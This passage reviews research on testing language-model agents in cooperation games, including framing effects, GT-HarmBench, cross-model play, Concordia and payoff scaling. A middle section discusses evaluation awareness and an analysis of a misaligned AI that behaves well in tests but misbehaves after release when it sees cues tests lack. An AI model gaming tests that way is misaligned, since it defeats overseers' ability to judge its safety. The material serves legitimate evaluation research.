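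The first version of the study wrongly reported a bluffing rate of exactly zero for both models under both new wordings, and concluded that changing the framing eliminated bluffing. The analysis program read its data from a field containing the history of play, which the logs for the new wordings lacked, and it returned 0 instead of reporting missing data. The models had answered properly, with only one invalid move out of 1,200. A rate of exactly zero in four separate conditions is a reason to check the raw replies.

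Even the corrected result doesn't show what GPT-4o-mini was responding to, because the wordings differed in two other ways. Only the original used the word "bluff" and gave a worked example of bluffing. The new versions also showed the permitted claims each round as a range starting from the player's own number, such as 2 to 6, whereas the original always showed 1 to 6 and explained the lower limit in a sentence. GPT-4o-mini may have bluffed less when the prompt called it bluffing than when the same act was presented only as choosing a number. Or the displayed range may have drawn its attention to the higher claims. These explanations could be separated by testing each way of showing the range with and without the word "bluff", which would take four prompts. Pechon-Elkins and Chun acknowledge that they have not run this test.

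Claude Haiku 4.5's rate stayed steady when the wording changed, but it was 73% in the study's main games, where the model mostly faced other models. Its rate may therefore still depend on the opponent.

### When the story ought to matter

Lorè and Heydari give the standard game-theoretic view that behaviour should stay the same if the incentives do. On this view, framing effects are a fault in either the agent or the measure. An evaluator measuring how willing a model is to give up points for a partner gets 98% with one set of stories and 37% with another, and neither figure is a sound measure of the model's willingness. The same objection applies to the fishery game, which several models passed only when it was retold as a story about household rubbish.

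The opposing view is that a payoff table leaves out much of what a sensible agent should consider. Knowing whether the other player is an ally or an enemy helps an agent predict what that player will do, and a story may also give the moves a moral meaning. MoralSim (Backmann et al., 2025) presents the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game in a plain version and in three moral settings, where the choice that earns most is also wrong, for example because it breaks a contract or violates users' privacy. Models differed sharply in how often they accepted a lower payoff to do the right thing, and these differences did not follow general capability in any simple way. Their choices were also strongly related to the type of game and to whether the agent's survival was threatened. A model that cooperates more when defection means breaking a contract is responding to relevant information, so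 in MoralSim it would be worrying if the story had no effect.

Experiments with people give this view some support, suggesting that a game's name often affects play by changing what players expect of each other. Bernold and colleagues describe a study by Ellingsen and colleagues in which the name of a prisoner's dilemma affected players when they moved at the same time but not when they moved in sequence. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2020), in *Framing effects in the prisoner’s dilemma but not in the dictator game*, found that describing a choice as giving or taking changed both behaviour and beliefs in the prisoner's dilemma. The same wording had no effect in a dictator game, where one player divides the money and the other has no say. Someone who wants to cooperate only with cooperators has reason to respond to a name that hints at the other player's intentions.

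Evaluators can use the same method by running each story twice, once with simultaneous moves and once with the model told that its partner has already cooperated. If the story's effect disappears in the second version, the story was probably changing what the model expected its partner to do. If the effect persists, it has another cause, such as a different view of what is right or a habit attached to certain words.

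Whether an effect of wording counts as error depends on the change. There is no good reason to cooperate more when cooperation is option A, so any effect of option order is error. The same goes for spacing, punctuation and synonyms. Pechon-Elkins and Chun cite work by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting changes that preserved the meaning changed one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. But changing an ally to an enemy could be a good reason to cooperate less. The evaluator should write down before the run which changes ought to matter and in which direction. Otherwise almost any result can be explained afterwards as either bias or good judgement.

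Relying on even a relevant cue can be a weakness if anyone can fake it. Lorè and Heydari point out that an opponent may choose the framing deliberately, and that a model may not realise this. GPT-4 cooperated in every game with a partner whom the prompt called a friend. A purchasing agent that behaved like this towards any supplier who wrote "as your long-standing partner" would lose its owner money. An evaluation could test for this by presenting the same friendly message with a record of past dealings that supports it, and then with one that contradicts it. An agent with good judgement should base its decision on the record.

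### Reporting a range and splitting the variance

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on two payoff tables, a prisoner's dilemma and a harmony game, each with three stories. The invented cooperation rates are:

| | Rivals | Colleagues | Friends | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 20% | 40% | 90% | 50% |
| **Harmony game** | 80% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| **Average** | 50% | 65% | 95% | 70% |

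For the prisoner's dilemma, the evaluator should report "50% on average, from 20% to 90% across three stories", because the average alone doesn't describe the result in any of the three. If the test compares several models, the evaluator should also report whether they rank in the same order in every story.

To divide the variation between payoffs and stories, the evaluator compares each average with the overall average of 70%:

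1. **Total.** The six rates differ from 70 by −50, −30, 20, 10, 20 and 30. The squares of these differences add up to 5,200.
2. **Payoffs.** The two row averages differ from 70 by −20 and 20. Each row has three cells, so payoffs account for 3 × (400 + 400) = 2,400, or 46% of the total.
3. **Stories.** The three column averages differ from 70 by −20, −5 and 25. Each column has two cells, so stories account for 2 × (400 + 25 + 625) = 2,100, or 40%.
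4. **Interaction.** The remaining 700, or 13%, arises because the story makes more difference in one game than in the other. Here, moving from rivals to friends adds 70 points in the prisoner's dilemma and only 20 in the harmony game.

The model in this example responds to payoffs and stories about equally. But the share of the variation that each accounts for depends heavily on which stories the evaluator picked. Without the story about friends, payoffs would account for 92% and stories for 7%. An evaluator should therefore choose, before seeing any results, stories that resemble the intended use, and publish the full table along with the shares.

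Chance also adds variation. In this example, the average squared difference between a cell and the overall average is 867. Random variation would add about 12 to that figure with 100 independent runs per cell, and about 123 with ten, which is slightly more than the 117 that the whole interaction contributes.

More runs don't make up for too few stories. After a thousand runs of a single story about rivals, the evaluator would know the rate for that story to within about 3 percentage points, but would still not know the rate for a different story about rivals. It is better to write 20 stories for each relationship and run each one 50 times, with half the runs in each option order. The evaluator should then calculate the margin of error from the differences between stories, for example by repeatedly drawing 20 stories at random from the set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the average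 each time.

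## Using realistic scenarios and checking whether agents recognise a test

Using twenty different stories about rivals keeps one odd story from skewing the results, but it doesn't fix a problem that all twenty share. A model may recognise a prisoner's dilemma in every story and repeat what it learned about that game from its training text. It may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in real use. These problems are separate, because a model can recognise the game without suspecting a test, and vice versa.

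### Disguising or altering a familiar game

Models can often identify a game from its rules, so leaving out its name may not stop them recognising it. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) kept the name and any mention of prison or crime out of its prompts, but the payoffs were still 4, 3, 1 and 0, in the order that defines a prisoner's dilemma. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) redescribed well-known games such as tic-tac-toe while keeping their structure. The models played both versions about equally well, making mistakes in each, and summaries of their reasoning often named the original game.

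Changing the rules so that the textbook answer loses is more informative. In one classic guessing game, each player names a number, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, usually two thirds. Thinking about what the others will do pushes a player's guess down towards zero. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) included a version with four thirds, where the same thinking pushes the guess up. The models, all of which are now old, answered every comprehension question correctly, but only those trained to reason before answering did better than random play, and even they did much worse than in the usual version.

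*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) applied this idea to several social games, using twelve open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, yet people often turn down offers below about a third of the points. In the altered version, a player who rejects gets 40 points, so rejecting any offer below 40 earns more than accepting it. A player repeating the usual human pattern would still accept offers of 33 or 37.

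At first the models made the offers themselves, and seven of the nine models in that analysis never faced an offer in the range where the two explanations differ. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, twenty times each. Only R1-Distill, the one model trained for reasoning, switched from rejecting to accepting at 40. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, close to the human pattern. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40.

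Qwen3-8B was evidently not repeating the human pattern, but it wasn't following the payoffs either. An average rejection rate can't show whether a model follows the payoffs. Gemma-2 rejected almost every offer, even in the ordinary game, where accepting always gives the higher payoff. If it had been tested only in the altered game, its high rejection rate could have looked like a sensible response to the payoffs.

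Qwen3-32B also showed a hint of using a memorised strategy in an altered prisoner's dilemma where cooperation always earned more. It cooperated in each of the first nine rounds, then defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting in the last round is standard advice for the original game, but it had no benefit in this one. Across the models, however, being able to name a game when asked did not predict how a model played it.

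Behaviour that looks memorised can have a simpler cause. In another of Bin Tareaf's games, 24 agents saw the same ten names in the same order, then met in random pairs and tried to say the same name. With five of the models, the agents matched in each of the first twenty meetings, always on the first name in the list, which looked like recall of the published experiment's outcome. When each agent received its own shuffled list, those groups needed 75 to 129 meetings to settle on a name, up from 50, the fewest the scoring rule could detect.

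There is also evidence that models do more than recite. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) entered models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments, where they finished in the middle or near the top. The paper accepts that the models know the literature on the game, but argues that memory alone would not help much against new and partly random opponents. It also cites the models' distinct styles and the reasons they gave for their moves. The best of this evidence is that the models adapted to unfamiliar opponents, but tit for tat, the most famous strategy, also adapts to any opponent. A stricter test would use opponents against which the famous strategies do badly.

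### How GT-HarmBench turns risks into games

Many evaluators hope that realistic scenarios will bring out behaviour that a bare payoff table does not. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, built the largest test of this kind covered here, with 1,535 scenarios in its current version and 2,009 in an earlier one. They started from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from AI, and used the model GPT-5.1 in three steps:

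1. **Matching.** GPT-5.1 read 1,612 risks and judged that 604 involved several parties making strategic choices. It matched each of these to every one of six games that might fit, about three per risk.
2. **Writing.** For each of the 1,816 resulting pairs, it wrote the story from both players' points of view, with two possible actions and a payoff table. The standard test shows models the story but not the table.
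3. **Filtering.** It graded each story from 0 to 10 for realism and for fit with the intended game. Cobben and colleagues kept the 84.5% that scored at least 8 on both.

In one scenario, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and accelerating their development, while a rival state faces the same choice. Other scenarios concern election manipulation, corrupted payment records and consent in a drug trial.

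A program confirmed that the payoffs had the right order in 1,530 of the 1,535 scenarios. Two members of the research team also sorted 30 stories by game without seeing the payoffs, and agreed with each other on 26. Neither check is quite enough, because the program didn't examine the prose that the models read, and the agreement figure doesn't show how often the two people identified the intended game. Because GPT-5.1 matched, wrote and graded the scenarios, its misunderstandings could have passed through all three steps.

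### The 39% of cases that went wrong

Each of the fifteen models tested played both sides of a story, reading each side separately. It succeeded if its two choices produced the highest total payoff for the players.

| Game | Scenarios | The difficulty | Average success | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | Each player gains by defecting | 47% | 2%, 98% |
| Chicken | 379 | Each wants the other to back down, and a clash is worst for both | 77% | 36%, 92% |
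| Stag hunt | 317 | Joint effort pays most but is risky if the partner drops out | 57% | 20%, 85% |
| Coordination | 180 | Both must choose the same option | 80% | 50%, 92% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 141 | Both must match, but they prefer different options | 47% | 23%, 68% |
| No Conflict | 28 | None: one option is best for both | nearly 100% | 96%, 100% |

Overall success was 61%, so the headline failure rate was 39%. That rate depends on the mix of games and would be 32% if all six counted equally. It also counts pairs of choices rather than individual ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides cooperated in 47% of cases and both defected in 32%. Most of the remaining cases had one of each, so roughly 57% of individual choices were cooperative. In Battle of the Sexes, the average of 47% is no better than two players would get by tossing coins.

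Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest overall success (87%) and Qwen3 30B the lowest (33%). Playing against itself inflates a cooperative model's score. When Cobben and colleagues recombined the answers to pair different models, average success among readable answers fell from 63% to 57%, with the largest drop in the prisoner's dilemma.

The order of the options also mattered. In a version of the coordination game with the payoffs stated, models matched in 85% of cases, partly by choosing whichever option came first. Randomising the order lowered the match rate by 10.5 percentage points on average. GPT-4o's rate fell from 69% to 52%, close to chance, while the rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell by only 3 to 6 points.

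Removing the story had a far larger effect. Claude 4.5 Opus reached mutual cooperation in 98% of the prisoner's dilemma games presented as stories, but in none of them when given only a payoff table. Across the 14 models tested both ways, mutual cooperation fell from about 50% to about 3%. Adding the payoffs to the stories also made models more self-interested on average, though several hardly changed.

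A bare payoff table may prompt a model to give the textbook answer, which is to defect. But the stories also involve people whom the table leaves out. In the drug-trial scenario, two psychiatrists choose between respecting informed consent and pressuring patients to enrol. Respecting consent counts as cooperation with the other psychiatrist, yet a model could choose it purely for the patients' sake. The score adds up only the two players' payoffs, so it can't distinguish concern for a partner from concern for outsiders.

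An evaluator could separate the two with stories in which cooperation between the players hurts outsiders, such as two companies agreeing to keep prices high. A model that cooperates in the drug trial but refuses to fix prices is probably responding to the harm to outsiders. This difference matters to a company with five purchasing agents because it wants them to help one another but not collude with suppliers.

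### When a mediator gives the answer

Cobben and colleagues also tested five remedies on six models by adding a short passage to each scenario. The passage described a message from the other player, a contract binding that player, a penalty for breaking an agreement, a payment for cooperating, or advice from a trusted mediator. Average success was 62% without a remedy. Contracts raised it by 3 percentage points and the mediator by 31, the largest gain.

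In the mediator's passage, the model read that a respected, independent expert recommended a particular action, which was always the one leading to the best joint outcome. A high score may therefore show only that models follow expert advice. An evaluator could test this by having the mediator recommend the harmful action in half the scenarios. If models follow that advice just as readily, the mediator has increased their obedience rather than their cooperation.

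Contracts and messages backfired in Chicken. Clashes rose from 6% of cases to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages, because models often pressed ahead when they read that the other side would back down. The contract existed only in the text. Each copy of the model read that the other had bound itself to back down, but both were still free to press ahead. A contract that restricted the other player's move would have prevented the clash, so this result is weak evidence about real contracts.

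### What realism adds, and what it leaves out

The stories show that testing these models with a payoff table alone would give a badly incomplete picture of them. But the stories don't hide the game, because each states all four outcomes and how much the narrator would like them, as a payoff table would. When Cobben and colleagues asked models which of the six games a scenario represented, GPT-5.1 identified the correct game 96.5% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 97.3%.

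The task is also much narrower than the story. A human narrator describes the problem, and the model recommends one of two listed actions. It doesn't have to notice the problem, find out what the other side wants or think of a third option, such as telephoning the rival minister. Nothing happens afterwards, so the model never has to keep to a decision that puts it at a disadvantage. Cobben and colleagues describe this as testing advice, and leave agents that act for themselves to future work. A purchasing agent that would advise a manager to share a budget fairly may still overspend when it places orders itself.

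A more realistic test would give the agents working order forms, incomplete information and messages from colleagues, and score what they did to the shared budget. However, the agents might still recognise it as a test.

### Measuring whether models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can distort an agent's score in either direction. The agent may cooperate because someone is watching, or defect because nobody will really lose money. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can spot a test when asked. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, then asked a model up to five questions about each one, such as whether the exchange arose from a genuine need. If four out of five answers point to a test, the transcript scores 0.8.

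The main result is the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and telling the two apart perfectly gives 1. The twelve models ranged from 0.76, for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

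Using questions chosen to suit one model could understate another's AUROC by up to 0.08. Every model rated transcripts produced by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, so comparing one model's tests with another model's real work would partly measure writing style. An evaluator of purchasing agents should therefore compare test logs with real purchasing logs from the same model. The tests that Li and colleagues discuss include coding tasks and knowledge questions, so their figures can't be applied directly to a fishery game. Their software could be used if the game runs in Inspect, a common framework for evaluations.

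Another method is to search a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. Cobben and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to search 2,666 pieces of reasoning from ten models, and it flagged only nine (0.34%). The search was for cases where a model recognised a test and changed its behaviour to pass, so cases where a model only noticed the test might not have been flagged. For five of the ten models, only summaries of the reasoning were available to search. The low rate suggests that the models rarely gamed the test openly, but it doesn't show that they believed the scenarios were real.

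Evaluators also need to decide which remarks count as recognising a test. The scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026) covers remarks from hedged suspicion to confident recognition, including comments about being in a simulated environment. In a village game whose prompt mentions a simulation, that rule would flag agents for repeating what they had been told. Similarly, "This is a prisoner's dilemma" is evidence that an agent recognises the game, but not necessarily that it recognises the test.

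Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for awareness that the model doesn't express. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activity of six open models that distinguished test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and it can mention the test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims should specify which kind of awareness they measure.

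System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, give further reason not to rely only on whether a model says it suspects a test. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that expressed awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over training. They also cite the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview on models that may recognise a test without saying so. They cite the Claude Opus 4.7 card, from the same month, on changes in safety-related behaviour when researchers altered internal activity linked to awareness. It is unknown how far these findings extend to groups of agents playing games.

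### Why running more tests may not help

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses how awareness of being tested would affect an AI that wants to misbehave after release. In the paper's example, a company runs 1,000 tests, releases the AI only if it passes them all, and then uses it 10,000 times.

If a bad AI misbehaved in a fixed 1% of cases, it would almost certainly fail at least one test. An AI that could always recognise a test would behave perfectly until its release, so its results would not help predict what it does next. If it could never tell tests from real use, and gained nothing from good behaviour, its best plan would be to misbehave about once in 1,000 cases. It would then have a 37% chance of passing, and if it passed, it would commit about ten harmful acts in use. Testing would therefore catch it more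 often than not, and the risk of being caught would make it misbehave rarely even if it passed.

The intermediate case is the most relevant to simulated workplaces. Suppose tests look ordinary, but real use often contains something no test could include, such as a bank's confirmation of a large payment. The AI can behave well until it sees such a confirmation and then misbehave. Another thousand tests without one would not reveal this.

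This argument assumes the worst case, an AI that plans strategically and cares only about what happens after release. It still gives evaluators a reason to spend less effort on extra runs and more on removing differences between the test and the job.

### Checks an evaluator can run

| Check | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|
| Alter the payoffs so that the textbook answer loses | A model that fails may have ignored the payoffs instead of recalling an answer |
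| Ask a separate copy to name the game | The model may recognise the game without using what it knows about it |
| Search the agents' reasoning for suspicion | Agents may recognise a test silently |
| Ask the model to tell test logs from real ones | It may not wonder about this unprompted, or may answer dishonestly |
| Look for awareness in internal activity | The signal may not affect behaviour, and outsiders can't examine most commercial models this way |

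Another experiment only requires editing prompts. The evaluator runs the same purchasing game with three openings: one that doesn't mention testing, one that calls the task a test and one that says the orders will reach real suppliers. If cooperation drops only when the agents read that the orders are real, the ordinary score probably overstates how well they cooperate. If all three results are the same, awareness of testing may not affect cooperation, or the agents may not have believed what they read. Asking separate copies of the agents whether they think the orders are real would help distinguish these explanations, although the question itself may make them suspicious.

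## Changing the partners, the stakes and the rules

The company's five purchasing agents might pass every check so far by understanding the payoffs, playing consistently under different wordings and showing no sign of suspecting a test. But if all five run on one model, the evaluator has tested that model only with copies of itself. In use, the agents will also meet agents that other firms built, handle orders of very different sizes and follow whatever rules the marketplace sets.

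### Why copies are easy partners

Suppose that in a pure coordination game, one model always picks the option listed first and another always picks the second. Each model would get a perfect score when tested with a copy of itself, but the two would fail every round when paired with each other.

In Madmoun and Lahlou's *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), groups of four agents played a stag hunt, a game in which working together is risky but has the highest payoff. Groups of four different models never cooperated, while groups made up of two pairs, each from one model family, cooperated 52.2% of the time. The two kinds of group may also have included different models, so the shared model family may not explain the whole gap. When the rules let each agent send one word before choosing, cooperation rose to 96.7% in the mixed groups, a larger increase than the change of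 partners produced, and to 100% in the paired groups.

In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel used more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models to study why models treat copies of themselves differently from other partners. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as they did with a copy. They apparently cooperated because they expected their partner to decide as they did, not because it was a copy.

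That expectation can make cooperation the better choice even in a single round. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose the partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability *b* and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2*b* points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperation is better when *b* is above one half. Evidential decision theorists accept this reasoning, but causal decision theorists reject it because the agent's choice doesn't cause the partner's.

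In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their partner was to them, from 0% to 100%. Six always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of cases when the stated similarity was 80%, and fell to zero at 100%.

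The source of the similarity score had little effect on the models' choices. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score compared the two agents' answers on a specific test, which in some runs was just random die rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly treated the random scores as meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. A supplier's agent could exploit this by claiming to be similar to the agent it is dealing with.

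Evaluators need to record what each agent knows about its partner. Sinishaw and colleagues told every model that the other player was a copy of itself, so their results may partly reflect the models being told this. Running the same game without that statement, and again with a different model as the partner, would show how much the results depend on the statement and on the partner.

### From Melting Pot to the Concordia contest

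Researchers who train agents by trial and error faced this problem earlier. Their *Melting Pot* benchmark tests whether these agents can handle unfamiliar players and situations in games where interests partly conflict. Its successor for language models was the Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024.

The contest's organisers started from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They extended this to *cooperative intelligence*, which also requires success with a wide range of co-players. The goals must be *mutual gains*, results that benefit the others as well, so an agent that earns a lot by cheating its partners would not qualify.

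Concordia is a program for text-based simulations. Agents describe in ordinary language what they try to do, and a language model called the Game Master decides what happens and tells them the result. The contest used five settings:

| Setting | What the agents do | Skills the organisers listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reality show | Play a series of small games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, with discussion before each choice | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, following conventions |
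| Pub coordination | Agree on a pub with friends who prefer different ones, when a pub may unexpectedly be closed | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| Haggling | Negotiate the price of fruit over several rounds | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labour action | Decide each day whether to strike for higher wages or keep working | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
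| State formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages that raiders threaten, and keep their own villagers on side | Negotiation, persuasion |

Each setting ran in two modes. In *resident* mode, copies of the tested agent outnumbered the organisers' own agents. In *visitor* mode, the organisers' agents were in the majority.

In a version of the strike with five workers, a resident test might put four copies of the agent with one worker who never strikes, to see whether the copies can keep up their strike while that worker gets the higher wages without taking part. A visitor test might put one copy among four workers who strike only if enough others do, to see whether the agent notices this custom and joins in. An agent that can cooperate only with copies of itself could do well in the first test and badly in the second.

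The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams wrote only the harness, which is the program around the model. This kept richer teams from buying an advantage, and it meant the contest compared harnesses rather than models. For two months, teams could test their agents on public scenarios. The organisers then ran the final versions on 14 hidden scenarios with new times, places, group sizes and co-players.

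At least two teams tried to take advantage of the resident mode. One team's agent looked for clones of itself to cooperate with, and another's switched strategy depending on whether it had allies of its own kind. They finished 20th and 23rd out of 26 agents, including a baseline called the "rational agent". Detecting copies was evidently not enough to win, though many other features of the two agents' designs could explain their places.

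The average score was 0.426, on a scale where 0 is the lowest and 1 the highest result theoretically possible in each scenario. The score doesn't measure how often agents cooperated. Results varied widely, and in one scenario the average approached 0.9. Only five agents did significantly better than the rational agent.

Changing the co-players also changed the ranking. The top five agents and the rational agent then played one another in a final. The previous leader had been 111 Elo points ahead of the rational agent, which implies winning about 65% of their encounters. In the final, it came last of the six on Elo, 26 points behind the rational agent. Three other ranking methods put it fourth, so its exact place is uncertain. The winner, which had been fourth, was designed to look for common ground while considering its own expected profit.

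### Did the contest measure cooperative skill?

Before the contest began, the organisers listed the skills each setting required, so they could not have chosen the labels to fit the results. If the contest measured those skills, agents should do worse in settings that require them. An average agent's expected score did fall by 10 to 20 percentage points for each of these requirements: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour.

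The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because each label applies to a whole setting and there are only five settings. The pub setting is the only one labelled "coordination", "hidden information" or "social networks", so if Gemma 2 struggled with long descriptions of pubs, all three skills would look difficult. A better test would vary one demand within a setting, for example by running the pub evenings with and without surprise closures.

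Even then, a lower score would show only that the demand made the task harder. To show that the contest measures persuasion, the organisers would need evidence that agents which persuade well elsewhere also do better in the scenarios that require it. They estimated a profile of each agent's abilities, and persuasion was the main ability that distinguished the best agents from the rational agent. But they estimated these profiles from the contest's own scores, using only the labels associated with lower scores, so the profiles don't independently confirm that the contest measures persuasion.

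Several teams reported that their agents scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones. A likely cause is *overfitting*, tuning an agent to the particular cases it practises on. But some hidden scenarios included co-players who offered no real chance to cooperate, and teams complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through. We therefore can't attribute the whole drop to overfitting, and the teams' reports don't establish how large the drop was.

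*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* acknowledges that the low scores may not reflect a basic limit of language models. Gemma 2 sometimes produced meaningless output, and much stronger models have appeared since 2024. The hidden scenarios were variations on the five settings that teams already knew, so an agent facing an entirely new kind of problem might lose even more of its public score.

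Experience in one game can also harm play in another. Madmoun and Lahlou gave agents written lessons from earlier games, including short prisoner's dilemmas, before a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish others. These agents earned 27.4% less than agents with no earlier games. When the researchers kept the same sequence of games but replaced the lessons with bland advice, agents earned more than those with no earlier games. The lessons evidently caused the lower earnings. Many agents wrote that betrayal was inevitable, although the new game gave them ways to prevent it.

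A model's behaviour in some game scenarios partly predicts its behaviour in others. Za and colleagues made such forecasts from between 5 and 10 scenarios, and accounted for 51% of the variation on average and 70% at best. These forecasts are useful for deciding what to test next, but they did not cover behaviour at work.

### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

Even with the same game and the same partner, larger payoffs can change the result. In standard theory, though, multiplying every payoff by 10 doesn't change the best replies or the equilibria.

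Han and colleagues tested this on five models, each playing a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. The payoffs were penalties to keep as low as possible: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection, and 0 for a lone defector while the partner got 10. They multiplied these by ten different numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000. The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rate across the ten scales:

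| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

For every model, the gap between the lowest and highest of its ten rates was larger than chance would explain. Grok 4.20 had both the lowest and the highest rate of any model, so an evaluator who used only one scale could have called it either ruthless or exceptionally cooperative. The average across the five models varied by only 15 percentage points, because some models became more cooperative as the numbers grew and others became less so.

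An agent could have a sensible reason to cooperate more at low stakes than at high stakes. Suppose it dislikes betraying a partner as much as it dislikes a penalty of 1. If the original penalties are multiplied by 0.1, defecting saves it at most 0.4 in a round, so it cooperates. If they are multiplied by 10, defecting saves it at least 20, so it defects. This doesn't explain the behavior of Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 Nano, which cooperated more at high stakes.

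Most of the large changes occurred at the smallest scales, where the prompt contained fractions such as 0.06. The models may have been reacting to how the numbers were written rather than to the stakes. An evaluator could test this by stating the same amount as 0.50 euros in one run and 50 cents in another, then checking whether cooperation differs.

The scale also changed how models responded to a description of their character. Han and colleagues told some agents "You are cooperative" and others "You are selfish". At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. At larger scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated more when told they were cooperative, while Qwen3 and Grok 4.20 still cooperated more when told they were selfish. The story may be partly responsible, because it casts the players as suspects under interrogation, and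 a "cooperative" suspect could be one who cooperates with the police by informing on the partner. The experiment can't confirm this, and the story alone would not explain why two models reversed at larger scales.

Comparisons between languages have a similar difficulty. For the same model, the effect of scale was about twice as large in some languages as in others. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties and then told agents to maximise their reward, and this contradiction may explain some of the difference.

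An earlier experiment with older models also found no common pattern. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, reported that GPT-4o became more selfish as the payoffs shrank, while Mistral Large became less so. A correction that works for one model could therefore make another model's score worse. It makes more sense to test the purchasing agents on orders of the sizes they will handle, perhaps 20, 2,000 and 200,000 euros, and report a separate cooperation rate for each.

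### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Changing the rules can turn cooperation into the selfish choice. *CoopEval* compared four such changes, which it calls *cooperation mechanisms*, in the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time, so each can reward or punish what the other did.
- **Reputation.** Players get a new partner each round and see that partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of the partner's earlier partners.
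- **Mediation.** Players may let a third party choose for them, and they know its plan in advance.
- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments to one another that depend on what each of them does.

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 shows how these changes work. Repetition can make cooperation the better strategy, as in the earlier example with tit for tat. Against a partner that retaliates, and with an 80% chance of another round after each one, steady cooperation earns 10 points on average and constant defection earns 7.

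A mediator could promise to cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. A player who delegates then never earns less than by defecting, and earns 2 points instead of 1 if the other player delegates too.

A contract could require each defector to give the other player 2 points. A lone defector would keep 1 of its 3 points, and its partner would have 2. If both defected, the transfers would cancel out. Cooperating would then earn 2 points and defecting would earn 1, whatever the other player did, so the dilemma would become a harmony game.

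In theory, every one of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation between selfish players, although reputation may need the fuller records. In practice, the results for six models differed widely. The table puts average payoffs on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happens after a simulation in which models that earn more become more common:

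| Rules | Equal mix of models | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.321 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, all the recent models defected nearly every time, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Repetition raised the average payoff more than halfway to the level of full cooperation, but with changing partners the payoff rose less than a third of the way. Results varied across the four games, so the margins of error are wide, at about 0.14 for both repetition and the better version of reputation.

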